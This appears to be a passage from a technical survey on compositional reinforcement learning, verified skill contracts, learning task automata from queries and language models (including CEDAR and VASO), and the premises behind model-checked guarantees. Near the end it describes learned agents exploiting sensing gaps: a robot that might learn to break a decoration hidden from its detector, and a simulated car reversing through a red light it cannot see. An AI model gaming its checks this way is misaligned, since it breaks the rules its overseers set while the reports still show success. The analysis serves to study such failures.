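The same calculation can run backwards, from a target for the whole task to training goals for the individual skills. Neary and colleagues set these goals by using an optimisation program to find the least demanding set of probabilities for the skills that still allows some plan to meet the target. A skill that the plan doesn't use gets a requirement of 0, so the method spends no training time on it.

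### The labyrinth experiments

Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, first tested this method on a labyrinth of rooms, some of which contain lava. The robot has to get from one corner to another with probability at least 0.95, and touching lava ends the run. It has 12 skills, each for crossing one room. In the simplest version, each action has a 10% chance of producing the effect of a different one. The 2023 version of the work added agents that see only part of the environment.

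The first plan took the shortest route, which used four skills and passed through the lava rooms. One skill had to cross the upper lava room with probability 0.97, but after its full budget of 500,000 training steps it succeeded in only 88% of test runs. Even with perfect skills for the other three parts of the route, the bound could not exceed 0.88. The program therefore lowered its estimate of what this skill could achieve and solved the planning problem again. The new plan went around the lava with five skills, each needing a success probability of 0.99. All five reached it, and the bound for the whole task rose above 0.95.

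The procedure also worked when the agent saw only a picture of its immediate surroundings. The skill for the lava room reached a success probability of 0.94, which gave a predicted 0.91 for the whole task, and the planner again switched to the longer route. In a third version, the agent rolled a ball through the labyrinth in a physics simulator. The separate skills met the target after 450,000 training steps, while a single policy trained for the whole task had not met it after more than 13 million. In the simplest version, the single policy succeeded after about 30 million steps, compared with fewer than two million for the separate skills. Neary and colleagues note that this comparison is unfair, because only the separate skills are trained with the entry and exit states known in advance.

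They also rearranged the same six rooms into four labyrinths and reused skills from one to the next. Earlier training had produced every skill the plan needed for the fourth labyrinth, so the high-level model predicted a success probability of at least 0.95 before the agent had taken any steps there. This prediction relies on each room behaving the same way in its new position. It helped that the policies observed the agent's location relative to the room's entrance rather than the whole labyrinth.

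### Where the probabilities come from

After each round of training, Neary and colleagues estimated the skill's success probability by running it 300 times from randomly chosen entry states. This estimates the average over entry states, but the contract depends on the lowest success probability from any entry state.

A delivery skill that always fails from one of its 50 entry states and always succeeds from the rest would score about 98%. But if the coffee skill before it always stops in that one state, the sequence never succeeds.

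Sampling error also compounds along the sequence. Suppose each of five skills succeeds in 297 of 300 test runs. Multiplying the observed rates gives 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951, just above the target. But the 95% lower confidence bound on each skill's average success rate is only 0.974, and 0.974⁵ ≈ 0.88. This figure doesn't account for the chance that one of the five confidence bounds is wrong.

Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of the minimum are rough, particularly for the rolling ball, which has infinitely many entry states. In the simplest labyrinth, the model's predictions closely matched the measured success rate of the whole sequence. So the estimates were good enough for planning, but they do not prove that the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.95. An engineer with a finite model of each room could use a model checker instead of estimates and get a proof about that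 model.

The contracts also assume that something stops each skill as soon as it reaches an exit state. A robot that sees its exact position can stop the skill itself, but one that sees only camera images might not notice that it has arrived. Neary and colleagues assume a mechanism that detects arrival.

### Sequences of any length

If skills can fail, the bound on the probability that the whole sequence succeeds falls as the sequence gets longer. For a hundred skills that each succeed with probability 0.99, the bound is about 0.37. If an engineer can prove that each skill always succeeds from every entry state, the bound does not fall with length.

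Jothimurugan (2023), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to a simulated model racing car. The track may consist of any sequence of five kinds of segment: straights, left and right turns, and sharp left and right turns. Each kind has an entry region and an exit region, which are sets of positions, speeds and directions. The proof requires two things:

- From every state in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region in a bounded time without touching a wall.
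- Every state in an exit region is also in the entry region of whichever segment comes next.

Together these imply that the car never crashes and keeps completing segments forever. For example, if the car can enter a segment up to 20 centimetres from the middle of the track and always leaves it within 10 centimetres of the middle, it is ready for the next segment no matter how many it has driven.

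Dividing the lap into segments also makes verification easier to compute. Reachable sets computed over a whole lap would become looser at every step, and most tools cannot analyse a neural controller for that long. Each check instead covers one segment and starts from a fixed entry region, so the looseness does not carry over. Separate skills can also use smaller networks, which are easier to analyse. Jothimurugan concludes that training skills separately makes the controllers easier to train and faster to verify.

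The car has no map, so a separate neural network infers the kind of segment it is in from its laser range sensor and selects the skill. The network will sometimes be wrong, because the sensor has a range of 5 metres and a sharp turn whose corner is further away looks exactly like a straight. The car may then drive the first part of the turn with the skill for straights, so proving that the sharp-turn skill works would not be enough. Jothimurugan's first condition applies to the complete controller, including the network that selects the skill and every skill it might select by mistake.

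Choosing suitable regions by hand is difficult, so an algorithm proposes them from simulated runs. It starts with small boxes of states. If a run starts inside an entry box but ends outside the matching exit box, the algorithm enlarges the exit box, and then the entry boxes of the following segments, to include the end state. The attempt fails if a box would have to include a state known to lead to a crash. A verification tool must still prove that the final boxes are correct, since simulation covers only some of their states. Jothimurugan had to repeat the whole procedure three or four times with different rewards before the proof succeeded.

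### Searching for a sequence that can be proved

In the racing example, the track determines the order of the skills. In a task such as "visit A and B in either order, avoiding the obstacles", the robot can choose, and some orders may be easier to prove safe than others. Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022), in *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, search for an order that they can verify. They start with a set of neural controllers, each trained to drive a drone to one region, and a requirement in co-safe LTL, which covers guarantees such as "deliver coffee at some point". The method has four steps:

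1. Translate the formula into a DFA. Each transition between two different states becomes a small task of reaching one region while avoiding others.
2. Choose a transition from the current DFA state and a controller trained for the region it requires.
3. Compute the drone's reachable sets under this controller until one lies entirely inside the target region. All the earlier sets must stay clear of the forbidden regions.
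4. Use the last reachable set as the starting set for the next transition. If no controller works, go back and try another path through the DFA.

Because each controller's check starts from all the states in which the previous controller could have stopped, the drone cannot begin a skill in an unchecked state. Nobody has to write the entry conditions in advance. But the result holds only for one sequence and one set of starting states, so a different order needs a new computation, whereas a proved contract can be reused in any sequence that respects it.

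In one test, the drone had to reach either of two regions. One controller had learned from 100 examples, compared with 16,000 for the others, and its reachable sets never settled inside its target. The search rejected this controller and verified the one for the other region. In another test, the drone had to visit the first region before the second, but the controller for the first region steered it through the second on the way. The search found no sequence it could verify.

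A safe sequence may exist despite such a result. The computed reachable sets are larger than the true ones, so they may touch an obstacle that the drone would miss. The search also accepts the first controller that completes a transition, even if another would leave the drone in a better position for the next skill.

This first method needs an exact linear model of the drone. In *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the model with a simulator that includes bounded random disturbances. They simulated one step from many sampled states, drew the smallest convex shape around the results and added a margin. With 600,000 samples and a margin of 0.03, each shape contains the true reachable set with probability at least 0.9996. A ground robot that had to visit two regions in order took 43 steps,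 so the lower bound on the probability for the whole sequence is 0.9996⁴³ ≈ 0.983.

They present this figure as a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the formula, but it reflects uncertainty from sampling during the analysis, not how often the robot fails. The robot succeeds every time under the assumed disturbances if all 43 shapes are correct, but the analysis does not estimate how often it fails if one of them is wrong.

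In a similar simulated task, using only 50,000 samples cut the computing time from 66 to 12 seconds but required a larger margin of 0.1. The larger shapes then overlapped the obstacles, and the method could no longer verify a sequence it had verified before.

Wang and colleagues also ran the 43-step sequence on a real robot from 11 starting states. It completed the task every time, but some of its paths went slightly outside the computed shapes, which shows that the simulator did not describe the robot perfectly. When they put oil on one of its wheels, the robot hit an obstacle. The oil probably caused larger disturbances than the analysis allowed for, so the collision does not contradict the proof. The 11 successful runs are too few to be strong evidence on their own.

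### Combining skills with "and" and "not"

Some tasks can't be done reliably by running existing skills in sequence. Suppose the robot has learned "go to the kitchen" without any rule about decorations. If the shortest path leads through the gallery, no sequence that includes this skill can guarantee a delivery without breakage. The robot needs a new skill, "go to the kitchen without breaking anything". Training a separate skill for every possible condition is impractical, because even three events allow 2^(2³) = 256 logically different conditions on a single step.

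*Automata-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Skill Composition* (2017) builds new skills from existing ones by taking the product of their automata. In *Skill Machines* (2022), Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues combine the skills' value functions directly. They train a few basic skills, called skill primitives, one for each event. Further primitives cover events that must not change during a skill, such as whether anything has been broken since the skill started. Each primitive learns a value Q(s, g, a), which estimates the future reward for taking action a in state s when the agent intends to stop with result g, a set of events that includes any rules broken on the way.

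Nangue Tasse and colleagues then combine these values as follows:

- For "A or B", take the larger of the two values.
- For "A and B", take the smaller.
- For "not A", take Q_max + Q_min − Q_A, where Q_max belongs to a task that rewards every result and Q_min to one that rewards none.

Suppose the robot in the five-place building is in the hall and gets a reward of 1 for stopping in the kitchen, with γ = 0.9 and Q_min = 0. The table gives the values of its two possible first moves towards the kitchen, for results that include coffee.

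| First move | Intended result | Coffee | Breakage | Coffee and no breakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | Coffee, nothing broken | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Passage | Coffee, after a breakage | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Gallery | Coffee, nothing broken | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gallery | Coffee, after a breakage | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

For each move, the robot considers the highest-valued result. The coffee primitive gives both the passage and the gallery 0.90, so the robot may well choose the gallery. The combined skill, which required no further training, gives the passage 0.90 and the gallery 0.

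A skill machine assigns one such combined skill to each state of the task's automaton. An algorithm plans on the automaton, ignoring the building, to find the most valuable transition out of each state. The combined skill aims for that transition and avoids any transition after which success is impossible. In the office DFA, the state "no coffee" gets the skill "coffee and no breakage", and "has coffee" gets "office and no breakage". The robot follows the skill for the current state until the DFA changes state.

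### What the skill-machine theorem guarantees

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that this policy is "satisficing", meaning it reaches an accepting state, though not necessarily by the best route. The proof assumes that actions have no random effects, that the primitives are optimal, and that the robot can bring about every transition of the automaton from every state of the environment.

They tested what happens when the last assumption fails. In a larger office with two coffee machines, they turned one machine's location into a trap the robot could not leave. The skill machine sent the robot to the nearest coffee, so the robot got stuck whenever it started closer to the trap. The plan on the automaton did not account for what the robot could do after getting the coffee.

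In a second test, the robot had to reach the office but not before collecting coffee. Doing both in a single step satisfies the literal requirement and is the shortest path through the automaton, so the skill machine directed the robot to a place that was both the office and a coffee machine. The robot failed every time because no such place existed. In both tests, the robot learned to complete the task when it continued training with Q-learning, starting from the skill machine.

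The method worked well where the assumptions roughly held. In the ordinary office gridworld, Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained 11 primitives once, for 100,000 steps, and used them for four tasks without further training. The results were close to those of the best agents trained directly on the tasks for 400,000 steps. Ordinary Q-learning failed completely at the hardest task, which was to deliver mail until none was left, then deliver coffee while people were in the office, and finally patrol four rooms, all without breaking a decoration.

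Nangue Tasse and colleagues also trained neural networks as primitives for a game in which the agent sees an image and collects coloured shapes. Average rewards over 100 runs were close to optimal, but the agent sometimes failed at the two tasks with the hardest constraints, one of which was to collect blue objects or squares but never blue squares. They attribute these failures to small errors in the primitives that add up over a run. For a continuous robot simulation, they show examples of successful paths but report no success rates.

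These failures matter because the paper concludes that the approach "guarantees that the resulting policy adheres to the logical task specification". The guarantee holds under the theorem's assumptions, but a trained network is rarely optimal, and the theorem does not bound the harm from small errors. For example, if the safe route to the kitchen takes 30 moves, its first move has a value of only 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05. If the network then gives the gallery a value of 0.1 for "coffee, nothing broken" instead of the correct 0, the combined skill leads the robot into the gallery.

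Testing the primitives separately would not reveal how often this happens. Success rates multiply along a sequence, but there is no similar rule for "and" and "not". If a coffee primitive and a breakage primitive each succeed in 99% of runs, the success rate for "coffee and no breakage" is still unknown. An engineer can still use the combination as a new skill, but has to check it from all its entry states before giving it its own contract.

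## Obtaining specifications from examples and from language

Every check described so far starts from a specification written by hand. Many people can easily tell whether a particular delivery was acceptable but could not write F(c ∧ X F o) ∧ G ¬d. Several methods therefore produce an automaton or a formula from easier material, such as verdicts on individual traces, demonstrations or a plain English sentence.

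### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Dana Angluin published the classic method in 1987. An algorithm, the learner, asks a teacher two kinds of question. The teacher may be a person or another program. In a membership question, the learner asks whether a particular trace is acceptable. In an equivalence question, the learner presents a complete DFA and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a trace that the DFA classifies wrongly.

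The learner cannot observe the states of the correct DFA directly, but it can infer that two traces lead to different states if some continuation makes one acceptable and the other not. It keeps a table with a row for each trace it is exploring and a column for each continuation it has tried, and each entry records whether the trace followed by the continuation is acceptable. The learner treats traces with identical rows as leading to the same state. If adding the same event to two such traces gives them different rows, it adds a column that separates them. If adding an event to a trace gives a row unlike that of any state so far, that row becomes a new state.

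For the office robot, we can leave out the steps in which nothing happens and write a trace as a list of events.

1. The learner asks about the empty trace and about c, o and d on their own. None is acceptable, so its first DFA has one state and rejects everything. The teacher returns the counterexample "c, o".
2. The empty trace and c have looked the same until now, but adding o makes only the second one acceptable. The learner adds the column "then o", which separates "no coffee" from "has coffee".
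3. The second DFA has the states "no coffee", "has coffee" and "done". A breakage merely sends it back to "no coffee", so it accepts "d, c, o", the delivery with breakage. The teacher returns this trace as a counterexample.
4. The learner adds the column "then c, o", which separates d from the empty trace. The third DFA has all four states and is correct.

| Trace so far | Acceptable now | Then o | Then c, o | State |
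|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | no | no | yes | no coffee |
| c | no | yes | yes | has coffee |
| c, o | yes | yes | yes | done |
| d | no | no | no | failed |

The process takes 43 membership questions and three equivalence questions. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* that, in general, learning a DFA with n states takes at most n − 1 equivalence questions. It also takes on the order of kn² + n log m membership questions, where k is the number of possible event sets and m is the length of the longest counterexample. With ten events that can occur in any combination, k is already 1,024.

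Equivalence questions are the weak point in practice, because a person who can't write the DFA is unlikely to spot an error in one. Most systems therefore test the proposed DFA on a set of traces instead and accept it if they find no mismatch. This can miss errors that appear only in rare traces.

### Learning from rewards and demonstrations

A reinforcement-learning agent that does not know the rule behind its rewards can infer it from the rewards instead of from a teacher. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) let the agent train with a guessed reward machine. When the rewards in an episode contradict the guess, the algorithm stores that episode and computes the smallest reward machine that agrees with all the stored ones. This is hard because the algorithm must work from whichever episodes occurred, and even deciding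 whether a machine with at most k states fits them is NP-complete. In a driving task with right-of-way rules, the agent found optimal policies within 100,000 steps, while two methods that did not infer a machine still received almost no reward after up to two million steps.

The 2020 algorithm uses the agent to answer Angluin's membership questions. To find out what reward the environment gives for a sequence of events, it temporarily gives the agent a reward of 1 each time the agent produces the next event in that sequence. If the agent hasn't produced the whole sequence after 500 episodes, the algorithm records a provisional "no" and corrects it if the sequence occurs later. In an office grid of 108 squares, the agent learned the first of three tasks in about 200,000 steps, while three competing methods had not learned it after a million. On the hardest task, it took 4.0 million steps,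 slightly fewer than the 2019 method's 4.5 million.

Xu and colleagues also prove that their 2020 algorithm converges to an optimal policy if episodes are long enough. For an environment with 108 squares, their formula requires more than 10³³ steps per episode. The experiments used between 200 and 800, so the proof doesn't apply to them. Both algorithms recover only the rule that generates the rewards, which someone must already have built into the environment.

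Specifications can be learned from demonstrations without a reward. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) recorded people moving wooden blocks and treated each position where blocks repeatedly came to rest as a sub-goal. Each automaton state is the set of sub-goals completed so far, and each transition's probability reflects how often the demonstrators chose it. The robot normally follows the most common order, but if a block is missing it can switch to another order that the automaton allows. In one simulated test, a policy trained by reinforcement learning moved a two-jointed arm to each target supplied by the automaton.

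People usually demonstrate only acceptable behaviour, so the algorithm cannot distinguish a forbidden order from one that nobody demonstrated. The automaton can also accept too many orders. If one person does A, B, C and another does B, A, D, both pass through the state "A and B completed", so the automaton also accepts A, B, D. The method counts each sub-goal only once per demonstration, so it could not learn that a patrol robot must keep returning to its charging point.

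Whole policies can also serve as examples. In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025) take the Markov chains induced by good and bad policies and use a model checker to find a short formula whose probability is higher under every good policy than under any bad one. In one test on a slippery grid, ten good policies had learned to reach a campsite without falling into a hole, and ten bad ones had learned only to reach the campsite. The algorithm found the formula "avoid the holes with probability above 0.76" in under two seconds.

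That formula describes only how the two groups differ, not the full requirement. It omits the campsite because both groups had trained to reach it. In another test, the good policies had to visit a and then b. Even with larger samples, the algorithm's formula required both visits but not their order.

### Asking about formulas

In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) learn LTLf formulas without equivalence questions. The learner lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the verdicts so far. It then looks for a trace on which its current best formula and another candidate disagree, and asks the user about that trace. Either answer eliminates at least one of the two formulas. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the other candidate without asking.

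Suppose a robot must make a delivery after each pickup and before the next one. A formula that only requires a delivery at some point after each pickup accepts the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver", while the correct formula rejects it. The user also rejects the trace, so the learner discards the weaker formula. In Roy and Huang's run of this example, the learner found the correct formula after 16 questions with the help of one plain-language hint, that a delivery should follow a pickup, and after 20 without it.

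Tests of the method covered 36 target formulas, with five runs for each. When the learner compared its best formula with all the rival formulas, it always found the target or an equivalent formula. It needed an average of 16.2 queries when it could query any trace, and 12.5 when it could query only traces possible in a given environment. These averages include the verdicts on an initial random sample.

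A simulated teacher that never made mistakes gave all the answers, so these results don't show how well the method works with human teachers. The learner was also given the size of the target to within one symbol. No target had more than seven symbols, but the office formula as written above has nine. In a single run with the size limit set to nine, the learner generated 31.4 million formulas and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

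Wrong hints did not harm this full comparison when the learner used them only to decide which rival formulas to try first, but its success rate fell to between 54% and 74% when it used them to exclude formulas.

Restricting the questions to one environment saves effort but can hide differences between specifications. In a simulated taxi world, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" are equivalent, since no delivery can happen without a pickup. If an engineer reuses the shorter formula in an environment where delivery is possible without a pickup, it will be a weaker requirement than the user intended.

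### Refining a specification that is too coarse

A specification can be correct and still give a learning agent too little guidance. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present a tool called AutoSpec for specifications in the SPECTRL language. It represents the task as a graph whose nodes are regions and whose edges are small tasks of reaching the next region safely. When the agent keeps failing on an edge, AutoSpec uses the recorded runs to try four changes in turn:

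- It shrinks the target region to the part that the agent has reached, and forbids areas where runs went wrong.
- It adds a waypoint halfway along the successful runs.
- It restricts the starting region to states from which the agent tends to succeed, so the preceding skill has to learn to stop there.
- It adds a detour through another region in the graph.

Any run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original, but the refined version may rule out acceptable runs. In one test, the target region included a blocked room that the agent could not leave. Excluding that room raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. In five 100-room mazes with random walls and targets, AutoSpec raised the average success rate from about 20% to about 60% and took about 60% more computing time.

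AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from. It could not help with the later edges when combined with a different learning algorithm, because that algorithm spread practice thinly over all the edges and the agent had never completed the later ones.

### CEDAR: a language model as the teacher

*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) applies Angluin's approach to instructions in English, such as "collect diamonds but sleep at night". A language model, GPT-5.5, answers the membership questions, and running the DFA in the environment replaces the equivalence questions. The main experiments use the video game Minecraft.

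CEDAR first needs a list of events. The game's programming interface provides 1,429 symbols for actions, objects and conditions such as nightfall. A search selects those that seem relevant to the instruction, and the language model removes the unnecessary ones. The model can choose only from the symbols provided, so if an instruction depends on having three cobblestones and no symbol represents that condition, no DFA over these events can express the instruction.

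The learner then queries the language model about one trace after another. Some answers will be wrong, and Angluin's original method would turn each error into a spurious state. If a random 10% of the answers are wrong, two traces that lead to the same state will appear to differ on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of continuations, because they appear to differ whenever exactly one of the two answers is wrong. CEDAR's learner tries many continuations and separates two states only if they differ more often than such errors would explain.

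This doesn't help if the language model has misunderstood the instruction, because the resulting errors are not random. Correcting them requires counterexamples, which override the model's answers. To test a skill, CEDAR follows the shortest path through the DFA to an accepting state. If the DFA accepts but the agent hasn't achieved the goal, or if every path is blocked, the recorded trace becomes a counterexample.

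Testing by execution finds some errors more reliably than others. Chen and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into correct skill DFAs, and testing found the fault in 94% of cases on average, but in only 49% for emerald ore.

CEDAR learns constraints as DFAs in the same way, except that a person may supply counterexamples. One of the researchers gave eight for "sleep at night", five for "mine only at night" and four for "stay in the windswept forest". Because the skill and the constraint are both DFAs, CEDAR can intersect them to get a controller that satisfies both. The diamond skill has seven states and the sleep rule has nine, but only 17 of the 63 possible pairs are reachable.

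Chen and colleagues compared CEDAR with Voyager and CodeAct, two agents in which a language model writes code. They also tested versions of both with an added assertion that checks whether the agent sleeps at night. Each agent had five attempts to find a diamond while obeying the sleep rule.

| Agent | Found a diamond | Obeyed the rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
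| Voyager with assertion | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| CodeAct | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| CodeAct with assertion | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| CEDAR | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The assertions take effect only when a piece of code finishes, so a long mining routine can continue into the night. In CEDAR, the sleep rule's state influences every step.

Five trials leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for CEDAR's joint success rate is 48% to 100%, and the interval for 0 of 5 is 0% to 52%. The difference is still unlikely to be chance. If the two agents were equally good and five of the ten trials succeeded, all five successes would be CEDAR's only once in 252 times.

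The second row of the table contains an error. If four of five runs found a diamond and two of five obeyed the rule, at least one run must have done both. It is also unclear how much human help CEDAR had. Chen and colleagues state that the comparison used no human counterexamples, but the sleep rule in their intersected controller has nine states, as does the one learned from eight human corrections.

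Learning a DFA takes more language-model queries at first but fewer overall. On the way to a first diamond, CEDAR had used 18 queries by the time it collected logs, while Voyager had used 4. By the time they found the diamond, CEDAR had used 37 and Voyager 75. With a library of stored skills, CEDAR made a diamond pickaxe in 23 of 25 attempts and Voyager in 17.

The intersected DFA accepts exactly the traces that both learned DFAs accept. This does not guarantee that it matches the English instruction, since either learned DFA may have captured the instruction wrongly. The language model and the person correcting it may share the same misunderstanding. CEDAR also cannot guarantee that the agent can always produce an accepted trace, because it has no model of what the game will do next. Chen and colleagues write that their learned constraints are not certified safety specifications.

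### VASO: counterexamples as written feedback

CEDAR corrects an automaton when a run fails. *VASO* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) instead corrects a written description of a skill when a model checker finds a fault in a plan. *VASO* calls this description a skill contract, but unlike the contracts in the previous section, it has no entry or exit conditions. It contains an LTL rule for the skill, a labelling function written as code, and a plan template. Fixed global rules, such as "stop after seeing a person", apply to every skill on the same robot.

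The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-5-nano, writes the contract from a task description, the robot's commands and the global rules.
2. The model checker NuSMV tests whether any trace can satisfy the skill's rule and the global rules together. If none can, the language model rewrites the rule.
3. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, uses the contract to write a plan, which is either a short program or a list of velocities. Software converts the plan into a finite model, and NuSMV checks it against the rules.
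4. If the plan breaks a rule, the first model receives a message naming that rule and revises the contract. The process then returns to step 3.

For example, one plan made a drone climb at 1 metre per second for 10 seconds, although the rules required it to stay below 10 metres. After one round of feedback, the revised contract halved the climbing speed.

The consistency test in step 2 is weak. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with a skill rule that makes the robot drive forward after seeing a person, which conflicts with the global rule to stop. But the test as they define it would not reject this pair, because a trace in which no person appears satisfies both rules.

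VASO was tested on a wheeled robot with five specifications and a drone with six, covering requirements such as speed, altitude, and stopping for people. With fewer than 100 plans for optimisation and under 20 minutes per skill, it reached 97.2% compliance according to the abstract (96.6% in the main comparison). A method that fine-tunes the language model on the model checker's results reached 93.5%. Another, which uses the same kind of feedback to improve an ordinary prompt, levelled off at about 85%.

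The compliance score is the average share of specifications that a plan satisfies, not the share of plans that satisfy all of them. If each plan had to meet five specifications, up to 14% of plans could have violated at least one with a score of 97.2%.

The optimised contracts also worked on new tasks of the same kind. For four skills, plans for new task descriptions scored 92–100% on the specifications and completed 80–96% of the tasks.

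All these figures depend on labelling functions that a language model wrote and nobody verified. Yang and colleagues describe one that left out the vertical component when computing the drone's speed. For a command with velocities of 0.8 m/s north, 0.6 m/s east and 0.5 m/s upward, it returned √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0 m/s, so the model checker approved the plan as within the limit of 1 m/s. The true speed is √(0.8² + 0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12 m/s, which exceeds the limit.

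They report that replacing the generated labels with handwritten ones changed the final score by less than one percentage point, but a small average difference doesn't rule out a serious error in one label. The feedback loop may also revise the labelling function and the skill's own rule, so a violation could disappear because the labels changed while the robot's behaviour stayed the same. The speed labels use the commanded speed, so the check would not detect wind pushing the drone above the limit.

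### What carries over to trained policies

Neither CEDAR nor VASO trains its skills by reinforcement learning. A CEDAR skill is an automaton that runs ready-made commands such as "mine" and "craft", and a VASO skill is text that helps a language model write plans. Their success rates are therefore no evidence of how well a trained policy would follow the same instructions.

The learned specifications can still be useful for trained policies. A DFA learned from a language model's answers is an ordinary DFA, so an engineer can use it in the product constructed for training, in a model checker or in a monitor. Chen and colleagues suggest using one as a shield around another controller, but they have not tested this. Counterexamples are also useful, but the policy then needs further training on the situations in which it failed, which takes more work than rewriting a text, as VASO does.

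CEDAR adds a constraint to a skill by intersecting the skill's DFA with the constraint's DFA. This immediately produces a new controller because the skill's DFA already contains the alternative paths. But for a neural policy, the intersection only identifies which of the policy's traces are acceptable, and the engineer still has to retrain the policy or filter its actions.

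## What a checked skill can still get wrong

Suppose a model checker has confirmed that the office robot makes a clean delivery with probability at least 0.9. The engineer would like to conclude that at least 90% of real runs will give people what they wanted. That conclusion needs four premises besides the result itself:

1. The model matches the world. In the real building, every action has the effects that it has in the model, with the same probabilities.
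2. The labelling function reports events correctly. For example, d appears in the trace exactly when a decoration breaks.
3. The specification matches what people meant. They would be satisfied with any run whose trace it accepts.
4. The policy that the model checker analysed is the policy that the robot runs.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows. If one is false, the skill may still behave well, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect it. An engineer who is 95% sure of each premise may be only 80% sure that all four hold, because the four 5% chances of error add up to 20% if no two errors can occur together.

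### Premise 1: the model matches the world

In the coarse model of the office, the robot strays into the gallery on one trip in twenty to the office, and the skill makes a clean delivery with probability 0.919. If we write e for the probability of straying, the same equations give a satisfaction probability of

0.6(1 − e) / (0.6 + 0.4e).

| Probability of straying (e) | Probability of a clean delivery | Meets a 90% requirement |
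|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.935 | yes |
| 5% | 0.919 | yes |
| 6% | 0.904 | yes |
| 7% | 0.889 | no |
| 10% | 0.844 | no |

The verdict changes at e = 6.25%, or one trip in 16. A freshly polished floor could raise e from 5% to that level. This increase adds half a percentage point to the risk each time the robot leaves the hall. Under this policy, the robot leaves about four times per run on average, so the risk of the whole run rises by about two points.

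If the engineer estimated the 5% by watching 200 trips, ten of which went astray, the 95% confidence interval for e is 2.4% to 9.0%. The satisfaction probability could then be anywhere between 0.86 and 0.96, so these observations are not enough to tell whether the skill meets the requirement.

The best response is to check a set of models instead of one. The engineer uses the model checker to find the lowest satisfaction probability for any value in the interval. Here that probability is 0.86, so the skill fails the worst-case check. If the robot kept straying at the same rate, the engineer would have to watch more than a thousand trips before the top of the interval fell below 6.25%.

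Storm can already analyse finite models with intervals. Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto work on the same problem for continuous systems with uncertain dynamics. One of their requirements is that a drone which reaches point A must reach point B 3 to 5 seconds later. They write it in signal temporal logic (STL), which extends temporal logic to real-valued measurements and time intervals.

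Intervals around a model's numbers allow for errors in those numbers, but even wide intervals don't cover possibilities the model leaves out, such as a locked door. Conditions can also change after the check. Slightly noisier sensors made the four-legged robot with the speed limit fail most of its runs.

Learned policies are especially vulnerable to such changes because, as Marzari and colleagues point out, a policy's actions determine which states it encounters. A robot that drifts slightly further left than the model predicts may reach a corner of the hall it never saw in training, and its actions there may take it further off course. A monitor can catch some of these cases by comparing the robot's moves with the model. If the robot makes a move the model rules out, the proof no longer applies, and the robot can stop and call for help.

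Sometimes nobody has the data for a realistic model. The 3.5% failure probability in the bridge-maintenance study depends on artificial deterioration rates and on the assumption that inspectors' ratings show each bridge's true condition. Gross cites evidence that trained inspectors' ratings of the same component can differ by several points on the ten-point scale, and that routine inspections have difficulty detecting internal corrosion. He keeps the assumption because a model with uncertain ratings would need data on inspectors' accuracy, which are rarely available. The policy might therefore do nothing about a bridge rated 6 whose true condition is 4, and the 3.5% does not include that risk.

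### Premise 2: the labelling function reports events correctly

Suppose the office robot's detector misses 5% of broken decorations, and the robot carries on delivering when it does. A run through the gallery should have the trace {d}, {c}, ∅, ∅, {o}. If the detector misses the breakage, the reported trace is ∅, {c}, ∅, ∅, {o}, the same as for a clean delivery. The DFA accepts it, and so would any other check that uses only the trace.

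In 10,000 runs of the skill with satisfaction probability 0.919, the robot breaks a decoration about 806 times, and the detector misses about 40 of these. If the robot completes the delivery in all 40 cases, about one in 230 accepted runs includes a breakage.

If the misses are random, the engineer can correct for them by dividing the measured breakage rate by 0.95. After 300 runs with no reported breakage, this correction raises the upper bound on the true rate only from 0.99% to 1.05%. But it assumes that the detector is equally likely to miss any breakage. Suppose the gallery has 20 decorations and one is hidden from the camera. The detector still misses 5% of breakages if the robot is equally likely to hit any decoration. But a robot that trains on the reported traces may learn a shortcut over the hidden decoration and break it in every run, while the DFA accepts all of those runs.

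*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a related failure in simulation. The agent had to drive along a road, pick up a package and return home without running a red light. It had only a forward-facing camera, so it could not see the light when it entered the intersection in reverse. One version of the agent treated a detector's best guess about whether each event had happened as a fact. It often reversed through the red light to save time, because it could not represent the possibility that it had just broken the rule.

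False alarms are a problem too, even with a good sensor. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* works through an example in an office grid of 108 squares, two of which have coffee. The sensor gives a signal 99% of the time when there is coffee and stays silent 99% of the time when there is none. For a robot that is equally likely to be on any square, the probability that a coffee signal is correct is

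(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65.

About a third of the signals are false because the robot is rarely at a coffee machine. A DFA that moves to "has coffee" at every signal would often send the robot to the office without coffee.

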